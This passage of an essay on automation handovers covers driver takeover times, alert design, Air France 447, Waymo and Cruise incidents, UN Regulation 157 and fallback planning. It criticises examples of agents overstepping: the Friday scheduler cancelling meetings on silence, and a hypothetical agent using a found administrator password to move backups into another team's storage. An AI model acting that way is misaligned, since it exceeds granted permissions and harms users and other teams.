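Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulator realism did not significantly affect takeover time, but even a very realistic simulator puts nobody in danger, so drivers may be less motivated to respond quickly.

Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second average with data on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, which they calculate averaged 1.14 seconds. The drivers in the manufacturers' data may have been more alert than ordinary customers. But Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road experiments in which people responded faster than in simulators, and faster still after several rides.

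Simulator results are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for setting a time limit. If a handheld tablet slows drivers in a simulator, it probably slows them on a motorway too, but the delay may differ. Drivers respond faster on roads, but this is weak evidence that they understand the situation, because their gaze takes a long time to return to normal.

### How much time to allow

The *time budget* is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Researchers have often used 7 seconds for distracted drivers. *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, cites their earlier experiment, in which drivers intervened after 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second one. Even with 7 seconds, the drivers had poor awareness of the situation.

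The budgets recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. They propose calculating it for each request:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. In the tabulated studies, the recommended budget exceeded the typical takeover time by 6 seconds on average, though the researchers used different standards of success. In one experiment on the buffer itself, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate.

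Suppose a driver is reading, and the designer allows for the slow takeover of 7.8 seconds calculated above. With a 4-second buffer, the driver needs about 12 seconds of warning, and a car at 120 km/h travels 400 metres in that time. If the car's sensors can detect the problem only 250 metres ahead, it can give 7.5 seconds of warning at that speed. To give 12 seconds, it would have to slow to 75 km/h. A car that detects that its driver is reading could therefore slow down before any problem arises, or forbid reading at higher speeds.

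A request can also come too early. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which a 7-second time budget was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. A car could adjust the budget using its speed, the traffic, the driver's gaze and whether their hands are near the wheel. Heart rate and other bodily signals are less dependable because movement and sensor noise disturb them.

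### Sound, light and vibration

A driver watching a film can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and vibration in the seat can reach someone wearing headphones. In a statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all 520 averages, a typical urgent request with a sound had a takeover time of 2.15 seconds. Removing the sound raised the time to 2.66 seconds, and adding vibration to the sound lowered it to 1.80 seconds.

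Refining the alert further brings smaller gains. One experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues compared every combination of light, sound and vibration for drivers who were watching a video. Average times ranged from 1.88 seconds for light with vibration to 2.42 seconds for light alone, and all three together averaged 1.95 seconds. Drivers' times varied by about a second within each condition, so these differences are modest. Alerts that indicate the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, but they could still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

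Drivers also have to distinguish a request from the car's other signals. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) examines vibrations that keep a driver informed about road conditions during automated driving. It argues that drivers are less likely to mistake this background information for a takeover request if it comes through a single sense, because takeover requests usually combine sound with an image.

### Early notices and urgent alerts

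A car may detect a possible problem before it can determine whether the driver will have to act. It can then issue a notice to get ready, followed by an urgent alert if necessary. Gold and colleagues tested the notice in a BMW simulator with 32 drivers who were doing a task on a screen.

The car notified the driver to monitor the road six seconds before it reached a possible hazard, and it kept driving itself. In one scene, a person standing beside a broken-down car stepped into the lane two seconds after the notice, leaving the driver four seconds to respond. No second alert sounded. Nothing dangerous happened in most of the other scenes, so drivers couldn't assume that every notice required action.

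Drivers who only watched the road failed to intervene in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 2 of 20 (10%) for those who also put their hands on the wheel. The difference could be chance (p = 0.087), and the researchers grouped drivers by what they did, so the more alert ones may have chosen to hold the wheel. Some drivers who failed to act had expected the automation to handle the hazard.

Drivers who did intervene did so 2.11 seconds after the hazard developed, compared with 1.70 seconds for people who had been driving manually throughout. Gold and colleagues would have expected about 2.5 seconds after an ordinary request with a 6-second budget, so they saw a small benefit from the notice. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because the hazard left only 4 seconds and drivers act sooner when they have less time.

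The drivers found the notices comfortable and useful but did not rate them as very safe. An early notice should therefore ask for an action the car can check, such as holding the wheel, and the car should still give an urgent alert if it detects that the danger has become real. When a limit is on the map, such as a tunnel or the end of a permitted stretch of motorway, the car can give the first notice well in advance. If a pedestrian steps out suddenly, there may be time for only one alert.

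### Assessors who kept watching

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied how eight professional driving assessors behaved with an automated lane keeping system, a Level 3 system that steers and controls speed in motorway traffic. The assessors, who train driving examiners in the Netherlands, were experts in driving but had no particular experience with such systems.

A hidden professional driver simulated the system while each assessor sat in the back of the car with a dummy steering wheel and a live picture of the road. In traffic jams, an experimenter triggered requests to take over, which appeared on a screen in orange if non-urgent and red if urgent, both with a sound. The assessors received 54 orange and 34 red requests, and took over another 43 times without one. Some assessors did this because the car was leaving a large gap that other drivers might cut into.

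With a few exceptions, such as one who briefly checked his phone, the assessors kept watching the traffic although Level 3 did not require it. The experiment encouraged this by making monitoring the system their primary task and having them describe their thoughts aloud. A supervised drive with eight assessors also reveals little about how a tired commuter would behave after six months. The study is stronger evidence of how people who are already paying attention react to a request.

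Most participants pressed the buttons to take over immediately, then worked out why the car had asked. When the experimenter asked one participant whether his takeover had been just a startle reaction, he agreed. Several were puzzled when they found no reason for the request. In some cases there was none, because the experimenters could issue requests at random. The researchers used a language model to find themes in the transcripts, and two other models produced similar themes.

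### What to put in the request

The assessors' search for a reason suggests that a request should give one. To answer well, an operator needs to know what the system detected, what remains uncertain, what the operator is being asked to do, and by when. The table applies this to a car and to a software agent adding up a year's sales.

| | Car on a motorway | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it detected | Lane markings end in 400 metres | Eleven monthly files, with March missing |
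| What is in doubt | Where the lane runs after that | Whether the March figures exist elsewhere |
| What it asks | Take the wheel and steer | Supply the file, approve an estimate or leave March out |
| By when | Within 12 seconds | Before the report goes out at 5 p.m. |

A driver has time for only a few words, while the user of the agent can read the whole message. The driver's alert should therefore start with the action ("take the wheel") and give the explanation on the display or in a second phrase. If a driver is likely to act before knowing the reason, the safest first action should be the most obvious one.

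A system that asks its operator for a judgement needs to ask a precise question. If a delivery robot asks "Is the pavement safe?", its operator has to guess which hazard prompted the question. Asking "Is a crane lifting anything above this stretch?" directs the operator's attention to the danger, though the operator may then overlook a different one. Showing a picture of the whole scene with the question would reduce that risk.

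### Whether to show the system's own guess

A classifier that defers to a person usually has a best guess. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do better when they see that guess. They used photographs taken in the Serengeti by automatic cameras, which wind and heat often trigger when no animal is there. The software deferred about 1% of the photographs to a person.

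Each of 198 participants viewed 80 photographs that a model had deferred and judged whether each one contained an animal. For a quarter of the photographs, the participant saw only the picture. For the others, the screen also showed the model's guess, a note that the model had deferred, or both.

Participants were right 61.9% of the time with the picture and the note, and 58.4% with only the picture. The researchers suspect that the note led people to expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder. Showing the guess lowered accuracy, which averaged 57.8% in the two conditions with a guess and 60.2% in the two without.

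The model's guess did harm because people and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult. Most participants already agreed with the model when it was right, so its guess could change few answers. When it was wrong, participants were also unsure, and unsure people follow a guess more readily. Compared with seeing the picture alone, seeing the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

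If *p* is the share of guesses that are right, the average effect in percentage points is

5.1*p* − 8.7(1 − *p*)

Showing the operator the model's guess breaks even when the model is right about 63% of the time. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Over all the photographs it deferred, it was right on 57.7%, still below the break-even point. A system with a well-chosen threshold defers the cases where its guesses are poor, so showing those guesses is often a bad idea. The 63% figure applies only to these photographs and participants, and Bondi and colleagues expect the results to vary with the task and people's expertise.

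Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a problem with the note that tells an operator the system is deferring. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, they asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. The patients were short of breath and could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. Software rated the likelihood of each condition. For one group of clinicians, it withheld its wrong ratings and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. The table covers the conditions for which the software's rating was wrong or withheld.

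| | No AI | Rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the ratings eliminated the unneeded treatments the ratings had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than when they worked without AI. They may have taken a blank beside "heart failure" to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a blank did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more doctors and older people, so experience may not explain the difference.

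Bondi and colleagues' participants either saw a guess or did not, whereas these clinicians saw some ratings and had to fill in the rest. A form requiring a separate yes or no for each withheld condition might prevent the omission, although the study did not test this. The result also affects the threshold. The operator's error rate, *h*, should be measured in people answering real requests, because they may perform differently when they work alone.

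### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, noticed the handover request immediately but never regained stable control. The request came when the airspeed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' conclusion that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the aircraft.

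| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot says that he has the controls, and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| 13–20 seconds | He reads out the messages on the display in a disorganised way |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display is valid again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and lasts 54 seconds |
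| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

All 228 people on board Air France Flight 447 died, although the crew's takeover time was excellent by the usual measure. The crew identified the fault within 11 seconds but did not work out what to do about it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Both had practised such a failure in a simulator in the previous year, but neither had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

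The aircraft also became harder to fly safely when the crew took over. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight-control system rejected the conflicting data and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The crew had to deal with this change along with the lost speed readings, a stall warning that had already sounded twice, briefly, and a series of messages.

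The stall warning later became misleading. It stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

The messages identified faults, but the crew needed an instruction. A single prominent line such as "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and thrust steady" would have given them a first action. Nobody can know whether two startled pilots would have followed it. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admits that designers hand control back when they don't know how to solve a problem, even if the person has no chance of solving it either. He prefers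 a computer that stays engaged and returns tasks only when the pilot is ready for them.

### The school bus in Austin

In January 2026, an automated car sent a clear question in good time and received a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the event in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

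At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty driverless Waymo car approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up pupils on the other side of the road, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then passed the bus.

A Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software over failures to stop for school buses.

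The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account doesn't explain why the assistant said no, what picture the assistant saw, or how strongly the car's software indicated that the signals were active.

Whether or not the wording contributed to the error, it combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Two separate questions, or a choice between "stop arms out", "stop arms in" and "can't tell", would make the answer easier to compare with the car's own data. The "can't tell" option would also let an assistant with a poor picture avoid guessing.

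### When to check the operator's answer

A system that asks for help usually has some evidence of its own, and an answer from a fallible person shouldn't erase it. Let *p* be the system's estimate, before it asks, that the bus's signals are active, and *e* the chance that an assistant gives the wrong answer. If the assistant says no, the chance that the signals are active is

*pe* / (*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*))

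The table uses an error rate of 5%. The last column assumes that a second assistant also says no, and that the two make their errors independently.

| System's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 84% | 22% |

Suppose that passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting a little longer. The car should proceed only if the chance of active signals is below 1%. One "No" is never enough in these examples, and two are enough only if the initial chance of active signals was 50%. In the other cases, the car should wait until the stop arms go in or the bus leaves. A second assistant who sees the same blurred picture may make the same mistake, in which case the last column is too optimistic.

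Applying this check to every answer would defeat the purpose of asking, because the system may be confidently wrong. A car that mistakes a parked bus for one with active signals could block the road while a person repeatedly tells it to move. The check is most useful when the answer permits the more dangerous action, the system has specific evidence against it, and waiting does little harm. If the assistant had answered "Yes", the car could have stayed put without checking. Even after a "No", the car should keep looking for the stop arms as it starts to move, and stop if it detects them.

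An aircraft can't pull over and wait, and on flight 447 the automation had also lost much of the data it needed to check the pilots. In its normal mode, the flight-control system would have limited the inputs that led to the stall, but the failure that disconnected the autopilot also removed that protection. Designers therefore need to identify which checks on the operator depend on the same data as the automation, and provide another source for those that must keep working after a handover.

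## What the system does when the operator cannot answer

Even a well-timed, well-worded request achieves nothing if the driver has fainted, the remote assistant is busy with another car or the user's phone is off. The designer therefore has to plan a fallback before the system goes into use. A system that gets no answer can keep waiting, ask someone else, put off the moment when the decision is needed, act on its best guess, or stop in a safe state. The best choice depends on how much harm waiting would do, how good the system's guess is, and whether a safe state exists.

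### The assistant that cancelled meetings

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe what happened when they tried the simplest fallbacks on themselves. Each member of their research group at the University of Southern California had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, ordered lunch, and could volunteer its user to give a talk. It contacted people through workstations, mobile phones and handheld organisers.

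The first version of Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for what to do and one for whether to ask the user first. When the rules called for asking, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while it waited for a user who never replied.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday decided alone. This helped, but new failures appeared when the agents began running around the clock. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

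When the operator did not answer within five minutes, the agent had to make the decision itself. It had asked for help because its judgement was poor in that kind of case, and it had gained no new information while waiting, so its guess was no better than before.

### Planning several steps

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single request with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody decides. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements to gain time, such as postponing the meeting. The original Friday used H alone. The version with the time limit used H(5)A, in which the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides alone. In HDA, the agent asks, gains more time if no answer comes, and then decides alone.

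To compare strategies, they take the expected quality of a decision, *Q*, and subtract the cost of having waited for it, *W*. If the agent asks a person and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here *p*(*t*) describes how likely the person is to answer at each moment, and the subscripts stand for the human and the agent. The first part covers the cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

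Suppose Friday has to decide whether to tell the other attendees of a meeting that its user is coming. The user always knows the right answer but takes 20 minutes to reply on average, and the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long Friday has waited. Friday's own guess is wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 100. Once the meeting is due to start, each minute that the attendees wait in the room adds a penalty of 3. Friday can postpone the meeting once, for a penalty of 10, so that they stay at their desks.

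| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ask when the meeting is due, and wait until the user answers | 60 |
| Ask when the meeting is due, and decide alone after 5 minutes | 37 |
| Decide alone at once | 30 |
| Postpone by 15 minutes, ask in the meantime, then decide alone | 24 |
| Ask a secretary who replies in 2 minutes and is wrong 10% of the time | 16 |
| Ask the user 15 minutes early, postpone by 15 minutes if there is no answer, then decide alone | 11 |

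The five-minute limit is worse than never asking, because the user answers within five minutes only 22% of the time, and the harm from waiting outweighs the benefit of those answers. Under the best plan, the system asks early, while waiting still does no harm, and postpones the meeting only in the 47% of cases where the user has not replied by the time it is due.

The numbers also show why postponing a meeting 50 times was a mistake. If every postponement carries a penalty of 10 regardless of its length, a 15-minute postponement is worthwhile because it gives a 53% chance of an answer that saves 30, for an expected saving of about 16. A five-minute postponement is not worthwhile, because it gives only a 22% chance, for an expected saving of about 7. An agent that considers only its next step could keep choosing these short delays, so Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, which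 looks ahead through possible sequences of steps and their penalties.

The revised Friday ran for months and made many thousands of decisions about when to act alone. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions sensible, but they still let users forbid or require particular actions. A user could rule out cancelling a meeting with the director, whatever the result of Friday's calculation. This protects against wrong estimates of harms or reply times. If the user is on a long flight, the 20-minute average reply time is far too short, and each postponement delays the meeting without bringing an answer.

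### From transition demand to standstill

A car on a motorway has much less time to wait for an answer. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out what a Level 3 automated lane keeping system must do if its driver does not respond. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and a treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

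For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must make its transition demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time after the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keep driving, and suspend films or other distractions on its own displays |
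| No later than 4 seconds | Escalate the demand |
| No earlier than 10 seconds | Begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre* if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights and slow to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Stay put until a person moves the car, with the system unavailable until the next engine start |

A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in the ten seconds before the manoeuvre may begin, then another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². For a planned event, the demand therefore has to come at least 524 metres ahead if the car holds its speed until it brakes, compared with about 200 metres at 60 km/h.

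The sensors may detect a fallen load too late for the car to wait for the driver. At 130 km/h, a car that detects the load 250 metres ahead will reach it in about 7 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle the hazard itself, with emergency braking if necessary. This goes further than the general definition of Level 3, which relies on the driver to respond. The ten-second rule doesn't apply after a severe failure, so the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, but the failure may leave it unable to meet all the other requirements.

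Even before it makes any request, the car must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movement. Without them, it must warn the driver immediately and make a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds. Suppose the driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, and the car uses the longest intervals allowed for these checks, then starts the manoeuvre as early as allowed. It would stop 64 seconds after the last sign of an alert driver, having travelled just over two kilometres.

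During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches off the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that the driver's eyes are on the road. This gives some protection against a driver who grabs the wheel before understanding the situation, but a driver who steers firmly enough can still override the system.

China is turning its recommended 2024 standard for automated driving into a legal requirement. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that the government published the mandatory version, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Level 3 cars will have to monitor whether the driver is capable of taking over. The standard also covers remote assistance, according to the technology news site TechNode.

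Stopping is the least bad option in these rules, but it is still risky. A car that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may reach the hard shoulder, but one that can't will stop in its own lane, where traffic behind may not expect it. The ten-second minimum is also too short for the slowest drivers to respond. A manufacturer may allow more time, and the car can slow down while it waits.

### When every car asks at once

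Each driver of a Level 3 car handles requests from only that car, so two cars can make requests at the same moment without competing for a person. Remote assistants each handle requests from many cars. This works as long as the requests come at different times, but when one cause triggers requests across the fleet, there are too few assistants to respond to them all at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars asked for confirmation in a short period that a backlog formed. Some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told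 its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical fleet shows how quickly a backlog can grow.

Suppose 300 cars share five operators, and each answer takes an operator 20 seconds. Together, the operators can give 900 answers an hour. On a normal day, each car asks once every ten hours of driving, so the fleet makes 30 requests an hour, which take ten minutes in total to answer. If the requests are independent, even 60 in one hour would be extremely unlikely, so the firm might reasonably conclude that it has too many operators.

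Then the power fails, and each car makes ten requests per hour of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would make 3,000 requests an hour, but the operators can answer only 900. Each car therefore gets an average of three answers an hour, or one every 20 minutes. It drives for about 6 minutes before it needs to ask again, then waits about 14 minutes for the answer. At any moment, about 210 of the 300 cars are standing still.

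Hiring more people is an expensive remedy for such a rare event. The firm would need at least 17 operators to keep up, and with ten, each car would still wait 4 minutes after every 6 minutes of driving. Reducing the number of requests works better. If the cars could handle four out of five dark signals without confirmation, each would make two requests per driving hour, and the fleet would make at most 600 an hour. Five operators could answer nearly all of these within seconds.

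Waymo chose this remedy and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The cost rule also supports it, because a queue lengthens the wait for each answer. But the same information could mislead a car at a junction where low sun hides working lights from the camera. The car would need to check for evidence of a working signal, such as cross traffic passing through without stopping, before it treated the junction as dark.

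An operator could also answer once for a whole district, telling every car to treat dark signals there as four-way stops. This saves a lot of work, but one mistake could then misdirect all 300 cars. The remote assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin misdirected only one.

If the queue grows anyway, a car blocking a fire engine should not wait behind 200 cars that are parked safely. Each car could send its location with its request, and the software could put cars in dangerous places first. The firm also needs to decide when cars should stop taking new passengers, since each further trip into the blackout brings more requests. It needs to plan where a whole fleet would pull over, too, because the nearest safe stopping place has room for only a few cars.

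### A fallback based on a false picture

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but only if the car has correctly identified its position and surroundings. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She was seriously injured.

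Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report to the boards of Cruise and its owner, General Motors, appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis found that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore left the traffic lane, which was the programmed response to that kind of collision.

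Exponent also found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras until the car finally stopped. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. This was another "unknown known", like the correct sensor reading that the 737 MAX software did not use.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company said the car would have remained stationary after the collision if it had been running the corrected version.

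A designer can choose a fallback like any other action, by comparing how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that pulling over with a person under the car is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. After contact with a pedestrian whom the car can no longer locate, no ordinary software could justify that much confidence. After a tyre failure on an empty motorway, the chance that someone is underneath would be far smaller, and blocking a lane would be more dangerous.

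A collision can also damage the sensors that the fallback depends on, or leave a person where those sensors can't detect them. The designer therefore has to ask which conditions make a fallback safe, and whether the system can still check them after the event that triggers the fallback. If it can't, its first step should do little harm even if those conditions don't hold. For a car that has just hit someone, this nearly always means staying still and calling a person.

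### The retreat from Level 3

Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported in November 2026 that Mercedes and BMW, the first carmakers to sell Level 3 in Germany, had stopped offering it for now, while robotaxis were gaining ground. The companies' reasons for leaving matter because engineers disagree about whether a handover to a driver within seconds can work at all.

BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand when it removed the system from its 7 Series, according to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*. The option had cost €6,000 and let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. According to S&P Global (2026), BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make a profit but that the company would pursue Level 3 if a viable business model emerged. A Mercedes spokesman similarly cited a narrow benefit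 and high development costs in Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3*. The Mercedes system could not operate in rain or at night.

These reasons are commercial, so the retreat is weak evidence that drivers fail to take over in time. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) agrees that the narrow operating domain and the price kept the system a novelty, but argues that the handover problem, which BMW had "managed rather than solved", also played a part.

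The commercial and technical explanations are connected. Low speed and good weather make the fallback easier, since a car at 60 km/h can stop in 35 metres with the braking that the UN regulation normally allows. But these limits also make the system often unavailable and takeover requests frequent. S&P Global cites "regular deactivation" as one reason the systems disappointed customers. A driver who has to take over whenever traffic speeds up or rain begins can't settle down to a film or a long piece of work.

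There is still a case for Level 3. At the launch, BMW Group said in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* that the system improved both comfort and safety. A planned handover at a motorway exit can begin a minute or more ahead, which is plenty of time for almost any driver who is awake. China is also writing requirements for Level 3 into law, which suggests its regulators think the arrangement can work.

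The case for handover is much weaker when the request is urgent. Some drivers will not answer within ten seconds, so the car has to be able to reach a safe state without them. A car that can do that reliably has much of what a Level 4 car needs, so its maker has paid for much of the development but is selling a feature that still needs a driver ready to take over. If the car can't do it reliably, safety depends on even the slowest drivers responding in time. Time-critical handover therefore seems workable as a convenience that avoids interrupting a journey, but a poor choice as the main protection against a crash.

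electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that Mercedes now offers a supervised system called Level 2++. The company also plans to let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, though Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn* notes that they must still pay attention. These drivers have to watch a car that drives well nearly all the time and notice the rare mistake it makes without an alert, whereas previously they had to return from a film within ten seconds.

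### Software agents without an answer

A software agent usually has more time than a car and more ways to use it. Suppose an agent is maintaining a company's database overnight and finds that the disk will be full by 6 a.m. It could free enough space by deleting old backups, but this needs approval from the user, who is asleep. The agent can ask the engineer on duty. It can also delay the problem by pausing a report that is filling the disk and isn't needed before noon. If neither works, it can stop accepting new entries, save its work and leave a clear message.

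The system might also find an administrator's password in a configuration file and use it to move the backups into another team's storage. This would solve the immediate problem, and people might not notice until that team ran out of space. But the user never approved this and might not think to forbid it.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* of September 2026 requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027, so it is not yet evidence of how agents trained on it will behave.

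Under such a rule, silence can't count as permission. Under Friday's five-minute limit, the agent had treated silence as permission to cancel the research meeting. An agent may still act alone on matters that its user has left to it, such as pausing the report, but the lack of a reply does not give it authority over other matters.

Failing a task can also do damage. A database that refuses new entries at 6 a.m. may stop a shop from taking orders, and an agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some duplicated and others missing. The rule works best when designers have made failure tolerable beforehand. They can have the agent copy and verify all the records before deleting any, so it can stop at any point without losing data. The agent can also check that it has every permission the job needs at the start, while the user is still awake to answer.

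## Preparing operators for failures without an alert

A fallback starts when the operator doesn't respond to the system's request for help. With an unknown unknown, the system sends no request, so the operator gets no prompt and the fallback never starts. Unless a bumper or another physical safeguard prevents the harm, a person has to notice unprompted that the car is leaving its lane, or that the sales report contains the wrong month's figures. Most experiments on how well people do this involve driving.

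### Cars that drift out of their lane

Mole and colleagues asked 20 people to supervise a simulated car that steered itself round a bend at 29 km/h. In each run, a constant error entered the steering and the car began to drift, but no light or sound warned the driver. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Each completed 192 runs, half of them while listening for target letters in a stream of spoken letters. The most severe of the 28 versions of the failure would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds, and the mildest in 19.5 seconds.

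The analysis leaves out one participant, who kept moving the wheel while the car was steering. The others did well. Without the listening task, they always took over inside the lane, and over all the runs the car left the road only nine times. Their timing followed a pattern. If *F* is the number of seconds the car would take to leave the road with nobody steering, the average driver took over with this many seconds to spare:

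0.33 + 0.36*F*

Drivers respond later to a gentle drift, but with more time to spare. They respond after 0.95 seconds when a failure leaves them 2 seconds, and after 3.5 seconds when it leaves them 6, so their margin grows from 1.05 to 2.5 seconds. The results fit the idea that drivers add up small signs of error until the total is large enough to act on, because a gentle drift gives them little to add up at first.

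The listening task cut the margin by about 0.1 seconds and led drivers to turn the wheel about 12% less in equally urgent situations.

An individual response could be much slower than average. About 61% of the spread in predicted margins came from variation within the same driver, and only 35% from differences between drivers. Choosing drivers with quick reactions would therefore not prevent most of the slow responses.

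To see what this means on a real road, suppose a car stops turning on a bend and carries straight on. Its centre reaches the edge of the lane after roughly

√(*wR*) / *v*

seconds, where *w* is the width of the lane, *R* the radius of the bend and *v* the speed. For a 3.65-metre lane, this gives 1.6 seconds on a rural bend with a 500-metre radius at 60 mph (97 km/h), and 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend with a 2,000-metre radius at 70 mph (113 km/h).

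Mole and colleagues counted a takeover as too late if less than half a second remained. For a failure that leaves 2 seconds, their model predicts that 1.3% of takeovers will be too late, or 4.4% with the listening task. But their participants had practised on dozens of failures. Drivers respond about one second more slowly to their first ordinary takeover request than to their next. When the researchers added that delay to the model, it predicted that the car would end up outside the lane in more than 75% of the failures on the two example bends.

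That last figure is an extrapolation from a slow car on an empty road, in a simulator that didn't move. In a real car, drivers might feel the drift before they saw it. Still, the average driver on the rural bend has only about 0.9 seconds to spare, so a one-second delay uses up the whole margin.

### Distraction and urgency

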